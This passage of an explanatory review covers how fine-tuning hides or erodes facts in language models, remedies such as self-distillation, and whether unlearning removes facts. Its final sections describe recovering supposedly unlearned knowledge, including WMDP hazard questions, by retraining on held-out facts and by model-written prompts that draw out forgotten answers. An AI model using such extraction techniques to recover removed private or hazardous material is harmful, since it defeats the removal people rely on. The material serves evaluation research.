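| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

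The largest direction accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical weight change, so most of the change from fine-tuning was still in place.

The correction also did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. In the run on real products, the corrected model recalled 34% of the new facts and 88% of the old ones. When the uncorrected model reached 34% on the new facts, it recalled only 73% of the old ones.

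The small transformers gave similar results. When recall was at its lowest, removing the largest direction raised it from 12% to 57% in the transformers without feed-forward layers and from 54% to 100% in those with them.

### Why recall returned with invented people but not with products

Old recall began to return as the model learned new facts about invented people, but when the new facts were about products, it kept falling even after the model had learned all of them. Removing the largest direction after 400 updates on products still raised old recall from 55% to 79%, which means many of those old facts were hidden rather than lost.

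Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how much can be inferred about the answers from the new subjects. An invented name gives no hint about the person's employer, so once the model has shifted toward the right group of answers, a further common shift can't help it choose among them. The model then has to learn each fact separately, and the common shift interferes with that.

A product's name often hints at its manufacturer. A car is probably made by a carmaker, so what the new facts have in common keeps helping the model choose the manufacturer. Training therefore tends to keep the shift, and the old facts stay hidden. If this is right, the patterns that make new facts easier to learn can also prevent old ones from returning.

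The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the two sets also differ in the number of attributes, the number of facts and whether the subjects are real. Fine-tuning on the same products with randomly assigned manufacturers would be a better test. If recall of the old facts then returned, the hints in the product names would probably be why it hadn't returned before.

### How far the explanation goes

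Even with invented people, the reported checkpoints show only a small recovery in OLMo 2 without help. Its recall of old facts was 87% before fine-tuning and 38% after 400 updates, though it may have been higher between the reported checkpoints. With four times as many invented people, recall fell further and stayed low for longer.

The simple network suggests why recovery is incomplete. Errors on the new facts drive the reversal of the shift, so the reversal fades as the model learns them, even if some of the shift remains. Erosion also continues during this time. In addition, the second weight matrix acquires a bias toward the new answers, which nothing reverses because the matrix comes after the normalization step. Keeping this matrix fixed during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

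OLMo 2 is the only pretrained model in the study, and the researchers chose new answers that did not overlap with the old ones. Other work suggests that narrow training often causes a shift common to many inputs. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 versions of seven models, each fine-tuned on a single subject or task. Fine-tuning had shifted the hidden states in a recognizable direction, even on unrelated text. A model trained on false facts about baking, for example, had shifted toward words such as "culinary". Undoing such shifts improved predictions of ordinary text in two of three models.

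They did not test factual recall, so their results are evidence that a common shift exists, but not that facts can be recovered. They also found little or no trace of this kind after broad chat training, and mixing ordinary text into the narrow training data made the shift much smaller. A model fine-tuned on varied data may therefore have little common shift to remove.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports an experiment closer to the one on OLMo 2. In a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, shrinking one new direction in each weight matrix to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting, while accuracy on the new task fell by only 0.1%. The experiment measured forgetting as worse prediction of pretraining text, which includes much besides facts.

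New facts can also replace old ones in a model's answers, and the old ones may not return. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen model twenty invented facts one after another. Of the model's wrong answers about facts it could no longer use at all, 69% contained material from a fact it had learned later. A shift toward the newest answers would produce errors like these, but O'Neill and colleagues did not identify the cause.

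It is also unclear whether the common shift explains the collapse that Zucchet and colleagues found. Their new people's answers appear to have come from the same lists as the old people's, not from a separate region. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, new answers spread this way led to a slow decline instead of a collapse. Zheng and colleagues also saw a collapse when the old and new people came from a single invented population. The models in both earlier studies stored far more people than the 4,000 in Palit and colleagues' transformer, so their facts may have been easier to disrupt. Either a collapse can occur without concentrated answers when a model holds many facts, or those collapses had a different cause.

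## When does fine-tuning damage the stored facts, and what prevents it?

Removing the common shift from OLMo 2 brought back many old facts, but Palit and colleagues also found that individual facts slowly eroded, which the same correction did not reverse. The amount of this damage depends on what the model learns during fine-tuning. To measure it, researchers fine-tune a model on a mixture of facts it already has and facts it doesn't, then test it on other facts that it could recall beforehand and that are not in the fine-tuning data.

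### Sorting facts by how reliably a model recalls them

This kind of experiment needs a way to decide which facts a model already has. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called SliCK, short for "sampling-based categorization of knowledge". They put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S with ten different sets of four worked examples. With each set, the model answered once by always choosing the most likely token and 16 more times with some randomness. The resulting 170 answers per question determine the fact's category.

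| Category | Most likely answer | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right with all ten sets | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right with some sets | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right, but at least one random answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
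| Unknown | Never right, and no random answer is either | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

SliCK tests recall, so a fact in the Unknown category could still be encoded in the model. But few of these facts were easy to retrieve. Even after fine-tuning on other facts, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly.

### Errors that come with new facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on equal-sized training sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the known examples much faster than the unknown ones, just as a Llama model learned medical codes faster when it had latent knowledge of them. Accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference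 to accuracy. After 50 epochs, when the model had learned every example, training with the unknown examples led to clearly lower accuracy than training on the same sets without them.

A simple equation accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that are known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are unknown and learned)

If half of the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. With such a training set, accuracy did fall from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

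The loss on some facts is much larger than the average loss. When all the training facts were unknown, the model still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% by the end of training.

Accuracy also fell on seven relations that were not in the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located could lead to errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general tendency to give answers it had no basis for. But the damage was smaller on these relations, with a coefficient for unknown facts of −3.0, compared with −8.3 on the relations in the training data, so the harm was partly general and partly tied to what the new facts were about.

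### New facts about Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

Kaplan and colleagues repeated this experiment with open models. Their main model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, reached 93% accuracy on HighlyKnown facts left out of the training, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%, so the new facts caused the 15-point drop, not fine-tuning itself. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown facts, by about 21 points in the 1.5-billion-weight model.

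Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations:

- **Behavior.** Training rewards the model for answering even when it has nothing stored, so it learns to answer without relying on what it has stored. Any unknown facts should then do similar damage.
- **Capacity.** New facts take up room in the weights and displace old ones. The damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.
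- **Interference.** Learning a new fact disturbs old facts with similar subjects. The damage should depend on similarity.

To separate these, they taught the model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question and the countries were the same in both cases, and the model learned all the new facts in both.

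When the subjects had realistic names, learning a million new facts lowered accuracy on the old ones by 39 points. With identifiers, accuracy never fell by more than 4 points, however many facts the model learned. Using invented countries or random labels as answers instead of real countries hardly changed the drops, which were still 38 to 41 points for names and about 4 for identifiers.

Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two parts of each invented name with random characters. The table shows the damage from fine-tuning on 10,000 new facts for each kind of name. Similarity is the average overlap between the hidden states of the invented places and those of real cities, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Before any fine-tuning, they measured it in the model's last layer.

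| Subjects of the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Drop on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are hard to explain if all unknown facts do equal harm, but a narrower version of the behavioral explanation could still account for them. The model might learn to guess a country whenever it sees a place name, and apply this habit to real places. Identifiers look nothing like place names, so the model could easily restrict the habit to identifiers. Names containing random characters would do an intermediate amount of harm. Interference predicts that the wrong answer for a real city will tend to be the country of the most similar invented place, so checking for this pattern could help distinguish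 the two explanations.

The evidence against limited capacity as the cause of the damage applies only to models with room to spare. Picking one of 200 countries takes about 7.6 bits, so a million such answers take 7.6 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, the model can hold about 3 billion bits. The new answers would need only about 0.25% of that, so capacity would matter only if a model were already almost full.

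### How learning about Bergadena changes the answer for Milan

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues use the same kind of associative memory as before. Suppose the model is learning that Bergadena is in Greece. One training update with step size η adds this to the matrix:

change in *W* = η (*u*_Greece − *ū*) *k*_Bergadenaᵀ

Here *u*_Greece is the answer vector for Greece, and *ū* is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for Bergadena. The update moves the model from what it now predicts toward Greece. Multiplying by Milan's key gives the change in the score of any answer *y* when the question is about Milan:

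change in score of *y* for Milan = η × [*u*_y · (*u*_Greece − *ū*)] × (*k*_Bergadena · *k*_Milan)

The part in square brackets depends only on the answers. The last part, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much of the update reaches Milan.

Suppose the model scores Italy 5.0 and Greece 4.7 as the country for Milan, so it narrowly gets the answer right. Before the update, it gives Bergadena a probability of 0.3 of being in Italy and 0.1 of being in Greece. If the answer vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the bracket is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for Greece and −0.3 for Italy. With η = 0.5 and an overlap of 0.7 between the keys, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.315 to about 5.02, and Italy's falls by 0.105 to about 4.90. The model now places Milan in Greece, although no training example mentioned Milan.

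If the identifier's key overlaps Milan's by only 0.1, the same update raises Greece's score to about 4.75 and lowers Italy's to about 4.99, so the model still places Milan in Italy.

When the new places are spread over many countries, their effects on Milan partly cancel. What remains behaves like random noise, and Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting as

probability of forgetting ≈ *g*( *m* / (η√(*S*/*d*)) )

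The margin *m* is the right answer's lead over its closest rival before fine-tuning, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. *S* is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. The function *g* falls as the quantity in brackets rises, so a fact with a large lead is safer. More new facts, more similar subjects or a higher learning rate increase the risk. This fits the greater loss of MaybeKnown facts, which presumably have smaller leads.

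For 10,000 new facts with an overlap of 0.7, *S* is 4,900. It would take 490,000 identifiers with an overlap of 0.1 to do the same damage.

The measured similarities fit the formula less well. If we take 0.45 as the overlap for identifiers, a million of them give an *S* of about 200,000, far more than the 5,000 or so for 10,000 realistic names. The identifiers should then do more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. For the formula to rank the two correctly, the identifiers' overlap would have to be less than a tenth of the names'. Much of the measured similarity may come from something all the subjects share that has little effect on which fact the model retrieves. Kaplan and colleagues say that their formula can predict only which conditions do more harm, not how much, and even predicting the order seems to require a better measure of overlap.

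### Are these facts lost or only harder to recall?

Kaplan and colleagues call the drop "factual forgetting", but they acknowledge that interference may damage recall "without erasing the knowledge". They do not try to recover the forgotten facts in their main experiments.

The formula alone does not settle the question. Every update adds a term to the matrix, so the term that links Milan to Italy is still in the sum, but a million other terms can outweigh it. Their combined effect is different for every old fact. Subtracting the common shift brought all the old facts back, but no single correction would do so in this case.

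There is indirect evidence for both possibilities. In the main test, the new answers were the same countries as the old answers, and when answers overlapped like this, Palit and colleagues saw steady erosion instead of a collapse that reverses. But worked examples in the prompt recovered many answers from the model that Gong and colleagues had fine-tuned on unknown facts from the same question collection.

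Zheng and colleagues' test for spurious forgetting could show whether the model that learned a million realistic names has lost the old facts it now gets wrong or still stores them. The test would involve briefly retraining the model on half of those facts and then asking it about the other half.

Place names often hint at a country, so the retraining might only teach the model to guess better. Researchers should try the same retraining on places whose countries the original model never knew. If accuracy rose just as much for those places, better guessing would explain the recovery.

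If the facts did not come back, trying the same procedure on a copy of the model saved earlier in training would show whether the procedure can recover facts of this kind at all.

O'Neill and colleagues provide indirect evidence, which is weaker than the evidence this test would give. In 54 cases, their model could no longer answer any question about a fact it had learned earlier. Training had raised the log-probability of a sentence stating the fact, and in the median case 69% of that increase remained. But training on many such sentences might make all sentences of that kind more probable, so a useful control would be a similar sentence about an invented fact that the model had never learned.

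### When a model has no room left

The experiments with invented places used only a small part of the model's capacity. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model is nearly full. They pretrained two models with only 6 million weights each on text that was mostly or entirely English, using 20 tokens per weight for one and 17,000 for the other. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish.

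During fine-tuning, the researchers penalized the models for changing their predictions on old text. They varied the strength of the penalty to measure how much Spanish a model could learn at each level of damage to its English. The lightly trained model improved in Spanish without getting worse in English, but the heavily trained model got worse in English with every gain in Spanish. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models did not reach the target for Spanish.

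Among models that started out equally good at predicting text, the larger ones forgot less. This fits the capacity explanation, but the experiments did not measure how much of their capacity the models had used, and they tested prediction of text instead of recall of facts. Most of the models had at most 46 million weights, but developers train some small commercial models on tens of thousands of tokens per weight, so the problem may well occur outside the laboratory.

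Limited capacity and interference can both cause forgetting. A model with no spare capacity has to lose some of what it has stored to store anything new. A model can also lose facts through interference, even with plenty of capacity left, if the new facts resemble the old ones.

### Preventing damage by learning fewer new facts

The simplest remedies avoid interference by keeping new facts out of the weights. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early or removing examples with facts the model didn't already know prevented most of the damage. However, the model fails to learn most of the new facts if training stops early, and all of them if the examples are removed.

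Another remedy tested was to replace the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know". The model then declined to answer about 40% of the test questions but was right on 61.8% of those it answered, both at the early stopping point and at the end of training. With the original answers, it answered every question, and its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between those two points. The 61.8% is higher partly because the model skipped questions it was likely to get wrong. This remedy also teaches the model no new facts.

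Training only on facts a model knows well can reduce its accuracy on facts it knows less well. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, it preserved HighlyKnown facts but reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown ones from about 15% to below 5%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the full mixture left that accuracy at about 14%. Gekhman and colleagues got higher overall accuracy by training on MaybeKnown examples (43.6%) than on HighlyKnown ones (40.5%). Examples that the model already answers reliably apparently give it little practice in retrieving weaker facts.

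Updating only the attention weights also keeps a model from learning new facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, this kept accuracy on old facts at 93.1%. However, they write in an appendix that updating all the attention weights does not prevent forgetting, which contradicts this figure.

Updating other parts of the model gave intermediate results. With one group of feed-forward weights, the model learned 24.2% of the new facts and kept 88.3% accuracy on the old ones. With another group, it learned 8.6% of the new facts and kept 91.8% accuracy on the old ones. Which weights are updated seems to matter mainly because it determines how many new facts the model can learn.

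### Keeping the model's predictions in place

Self-distillation, the method Kaplan and colleagues recommend, lets the model learn new facts but penalizes it for changing its other predictions. They first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and save a copy. Training then continues on all the facts, with a penalty for moving away from the copy's predictions:

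total error = error on the training answers + λ × KL(copy, model)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the copy gives each possible token *y* a probability *p*(*y*) and the model gives it *q*(*y*), then

KL(copy, model) = Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

Suppose the copy gives Italy 90% and Greece 10%. If the new model gives Italy 85% and Greece 15%, the penalty is about 0.01. If it gives each 50%, the penalty is about 0.37.

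The next table compares this with other methods on the same 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to the weights that seem most important for old facts.

| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known facts only | None | 95.8% |
| Attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
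| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| The same, with a much stronger penalty | 44.4% | 86.9% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2 and lowered the score on new facts by only about one point. A stronger penalty preserved more old facts but made the new ones much slower to learn.

Penalties on the weights protected old facts less because they restrict every change to some extent, including changes that would not affect those facts. The penalty on predictions acts directly on the scores that interference disturbs. It worked almost as well when Kaplan and colleagues applied it only to the copy's 76 most probable tokens at each position, but applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. Protection seems to depend on preserving the order among plausible answers, such as Italy and Greece for Milan.

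The method also helped with more ordinary training data. After ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions, the model's accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest level any version had reached. The gap was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 when only the attention weights were updated. Ratings of how well the model followed instructions rose from 38.8% to 50.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention-only updates. The tests were small, with 229 factual questions and 200 instructions. Compared with its own starting point, the ordinary version had lost only 2.6 points, or about six questions.

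### Distillation and replay on other text

Chen and colleagues apply a similar penalty to text unrelated to the new task. Their method, Recall-Anchored Distillation, combines training on medical questions with 10,000 passages of Wikipedia-style text. On each passage, it penalizes the model when its next-token predictions move away from those of the original model. They compared this with replay, in which the model instead learns to predict the actual next token in the same passages. The table gives exact-match scores on TriviaQA.

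| Training | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.03 | 32.96 | 30.57 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.95 | 23.27 | 1.04 |
| With replay | 32.87 | 16.09 | 3.39 |
| With Recall-Anchored Distillation | 51.62 | 23.68 | 9.04 |

Distillation recovered 36% of the loss in Llama, 27% in the smaller Qwen model and only 4% in the larger one. Most of Llama's errors after ordinary fine-tuning were answers that were too long or in the wrong format, so part of the improvement may come from keeping answers short rather than from protecting facts.

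Replay lowered the score further in two of the three models, even though training again on old material should help a model remember it. The replayed passages, however, were not necessarily ones the model had learned before, and it had to adjust to their exact wording. Marek and colleagues found the same effect when they fine-tuned a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary training on a substitute for Llama's pretraining text increased forgetting on science and general knowledge tests. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on the same text almost eliminated the forgetting.

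Developers can use this kind of penalty even if they don't have the original pretraining data. Marek and colleagues gave the Llama model only the marker that begins a text, and it produced passages resembling its pretraining data. Penalizing changes on those passages worked equally well.

Replay can also work when it uses the model's own answers to earlier tasks. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model lost an average of 13.93 points on earlier tasks after learning a series of new ones. Adding replayed examples equal to 10% of the earlier data reduced the loss to 0.65 points, and adding 1% reduced it to 2.29. These scores were for whole tasks, so we can't tell what happened to individual facts.

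Chen and colleagues don't report whether models learn fewer new facts with their method. Accuracy on medical questions was between 0.3 points lower and 0.7 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and training took at most about 1.4 hours longer. But those scores may reflect how well the models learned the question format more than how many medical facts they gained. Marek and colleagues measured how well their model predicted the new material, which also doesn't directly show how many facts it learned.

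### How the new facts are written

A model also forgets less if its later training presents each new fact in several ways. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts, using either one statement in two fixed formats or 24 varied examples for each fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. By the end, the model trained on varied examples correctly answered 46% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 1% for the model trained on repeated statements.

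A further experiment separately varied how the model was taught one original fact and the ten that followed it. The model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact when the later facts were taught as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they were taught through varied examples. How the original fact had been taught made no clear difference.

This remedy does not appear to weaken the new facts, since varied examples also made them easier for the model to use. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that it may work only because repeating a sentence changes the weights more than varied examples do. After the model was taught twenty facts with varied examples, its average score on a small set of mathematics, general knowledge and formatting questions still fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

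### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, which researchers call on-policy training. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning is off-policy because the answers come from another source.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training dozens of versions of a Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. At the same accuracy on the new task, the versions trained with reinforcement learning did better on unrelated tests. The difference was largest for mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on those tests.

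Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to how far training moves the model's predictions on the new task, again measured by KL divergence. This distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image classifier. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behavior. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the small classifier's own predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

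Other studies suggest that on-policy data, which the model generates itself, helps limit forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that a model also forgets much less during supervised fine-tuning if it generates new training answers at every epoch, but generating them only once at the start is not enough. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a Qwen model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

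More recent results suggest that a high learning rate explains much of the difference. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) lowered the learning rate and batch size in a case where supervised fine-tuning had appeared to cause severe forgetting. The model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but retained 9.27 points more on earlier abilities. In another case, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the learning rate and the source of the training answers separately, and also found that the learning rate governs forgetting.

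These results weaken the case that on-policy training is necessary, but they don't fully explain the earlier results. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings and compared the best versions of each method. The largest difference they found was in mathematics, which Joshi and colleagues didn't include as a new task in their main experiments. A model trained at a lower learning rate also needs more updates to learn the same material. A badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain the 15-point loss of facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, since they chose theirs by considering both new learning and errors on old facts.

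All these comparisons use broad benchmarks, which mix facts with reasoning and the ability to follow instructions. O'Neill and colleagues provide some evidence about individual facts. They gave a copy of the model a new fact in its prompt, had it answer questions, and trained the model to make the same predictions without the fact in its prompt. After training on twenty facts, the model correctly answered 13% of questions about earlier ones if the copy had written the training answers, and 27% to 31% if the model had written its own. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on varied examples reached 46%. These figures don't measure forgetting alone, because the final score also depends on how well the model first learned each fact.

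Reinforcement learning has a more basic limitation for teaching new facts. The model would rarely if ever earn a reward for a fact in the Unknown category, which it failed to produce in 170 attempts. Having the model write its own training answers with the fact in the prompt avoids this problem, because the model can read the fact instead of having to recall it.

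## Does training a model to forget a fact remove it?

Developers usually try to keep a model from forgetting, but sometimes they want it to forget. Eldan and Russinovich's *Making LLMs forget* mentions material that developers may need to remove after training, including copyrighted text, private information, false data and harmful content. The surest method is to delete the material from the training data and pretrain the model again, but that is too expensive to repeat for every request. Unlearning is an attempt to get the same result with a short period of further training.

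Ordinary fine-tuning often hides facts without erasing them, and unlearning might do the same. Hiding a home address would not be enough for someone who wants it removed from a model, because a different question or later training could bring it back.

### What would count as removal

Researchers usually compare an unlearned model with one trained on the same data except for the material to be forgotten. Most benchmarks compare how the two models behave, which doesn't show whether their weights hold the same information.

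Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by the weights instead. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but suppose it had been 1949 and the training text had said so. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not be predictably different in that case. In symbols,

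*I*(*U*(θ), *Y*) = 0

Here θ stands for the weights before unlearning, *U*(θ) for the weights afterwards, and *Y* for the answer. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

A model can fail this standard because unlearning lowered the probability of the right answer too much. If 1948 becomes far less likely than every other year, the model never gives the right answer, but anyone who can see its probabilities can pick out 1948. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* reports a related problem. Its audits still detected traces of the removed text, and unlearning sometimes made it easier for an attacker to work out what the developer had wanted to remove.

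### How unlearning methods work

One family of methods lowers the probability of the old answers. Gradient difference, for example, reverses ordinary training on the material to forget and continues it on other material:

total error = −(error on material to forget) + α × (error on material to keep)

Training reduces this total, which makes the model worse at the first kind of material. The value of α controls how strongly training protects the model's performance on the rest. Without that protection, the model can lose many other abilities. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) is a gentler version that penalizes the old answers relative to how probable they were in a reference copy of the model.

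Another family of methods disturbs the model's hidden states. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the hidden states in some layers toward a random direction when the text is about the targeted subject, and penalizes changes to them on other text.

The remaining methods train the model on substitute answers. Deeb and Roger tested a simple one, which trains on a false statement for each wrong option of a multiple-choice question. Earlier, Eldan and Russinovich estimated what a model would have written if it had never read the Harry Potter books, and trained it to write that.

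None of these methods directly requires removing the old link. In the two-tower memory, either removing the Seattle term or strengthening the link to Toronto would be enough for a method that evaluates only the answer.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A common test for hidden knowledge is to retrain the model on the forgotten material and see how fast it relearns. But the retraining supplies the answers, and without a baseline we can't say what speed would indicate that the model already had them. Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests add so much new information that they re-teach what they are supposed to detect.

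Deeb and Roger avoid this by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others. They choose facts that the model knows and that can't be inferred from one another, then randomly divide them into five parts. After unlearning all five, they retrain the model on four and test it on the fifth. If the model can now answer questions about the fifth part, those facts must have remained in its weights after unlearning. Retraining on four parts may make the fifth accessible again because unlearning treated all the facts alike. Zheng and colleagues used the same logic to detect spurious forgetting.

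They applied the test mainly to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, after using gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers to make it forget. Three of their datasets contained facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, academic questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. They removed WMDP questions that relied on the same information as others, and split MMLU so that each part contained different groups of subjects.

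Unlearning used ordinary sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. The result is therefore a measure of recognition:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Among unlearned models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material they were meant to keep, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three sets of pretraining facts. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%, the level of guessing on a four-option test, retraining restored most of the accuracy on the years of events.

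Guessing somewhat inflates the 88% recovery rate. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions and the retrained one scores 70.4%, the recovery rate is 88%. Correcting for guessing with the earlier formula, the original model recognizes about 73% of the answers and the retrained one about 61%, so about 83% of the recognized facts came back. A model that had lost every fact would still have a recovery rate of 31% from guessing alone. The correction is too small to change the conclusion that these methods left most of the facts in the weights.

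### Facts learned in fine-tuning

The result was different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on randomly generated names and birth years, then trained it to forget them. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% for the other two methods.

That is close to what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would score. When Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the birthdays, its best accuracy was 31.2%. This is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing because they reported the best of many training settings. The control also shows that the retraining did not teach the test answers. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers may therefore have removed most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse,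 and warn that benchmarks built on newly taught facts may make unlearning look more effective than it is for facts from pretraining.

A low recovery rate could also mean that the test missed hidden facts. To check, the researchers built a model whose facts were certain to survive unlearning. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers until it reached 98% accuracy. They then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the weights that had learned the birthdays could not change. They also required the model to remember other people's birthdays, so that it could not simply stop answering birthday questions.

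Unlearning lowered accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 35%, compared with 82% on those it was meant to keep. Retraining raised accuracy on the targeted ones to 83%, so the test recovered nearly everything that unlearning had specifically hidden. The test might still miss facts if a method hid each one in an unrelated way, because restoring access to some would not restore access to the others.

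The 88% figure describes methods available in 2024. Deeb and Roger also tested a model protected by RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. After a wider search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy from it as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

More recent methods do better on standard measures. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method and one other kept the probability of forgotten answers at or below 1% on a benchmark of fictional authors, while preserving most of the model's general ability. But a sentence with a probability of 1% can still be more likely than any other sentence, so a low probability is weaker evidence of removal than a failure to recover held-out facts.

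### Near-perfect scores and leaked answers

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark, TOFU, to compare standard scores with a more demanding test. TOFU contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on all of them, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors.

The main standard score, forget quality, compares the unlearned model's behavior on questions about the forgotten authors with that of a model never trained on them. A score near 1 means the comparison showed little difference between the models, not that nearly all the facts are gone.

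For the version with two forgotten authors, another language model wrote prompts in eight styles to draw out the answers to all 40 questions, and revised the prompts that failed. A judge model then scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Responses with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 87.5% |
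| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Even prompts in the "direct" style produced leaks 77.5% to 82.5% of the time. Either the models had hardly stopped giving the answers, or the judge counted too many responses as leaks.

The judge may have been too generous. A person who checked ten responses agreed with it on seven, and in two of the other three the judge had counted plausible but wrong answers as leaks. Some correct answers were also easy to guess. For example, Gupta and colleagues highlight a response that gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. To know how much of the 73% to 84% reflects stored facts, we would need the leak rate for a model never trained on these authors.

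Guessing probably doesn't explain all the leaks. If leaks occurred mainly on questions with obvious answers, the same questions should leak whichever method was used. But the correlations between methods were weak (about −0.02 to 0.29), though an unreliable judge could also weaken them. The study is therefore strong evidence that a high forget quality score doesn't establish removal, but weaker evidence that three-quarters of the facts remained in the model.

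The measured leak rate was much lower, at 2.95%, when the researchers asked the same questions in seven other languages, but the test may have missed correct answers. It measured how many words a response shared with the reference answer. If a model answered a Hindi question correctly in Hindi, its response would share few words with an English reference, which may be why the rate was zero in Hindi, Arabic and Japanese.

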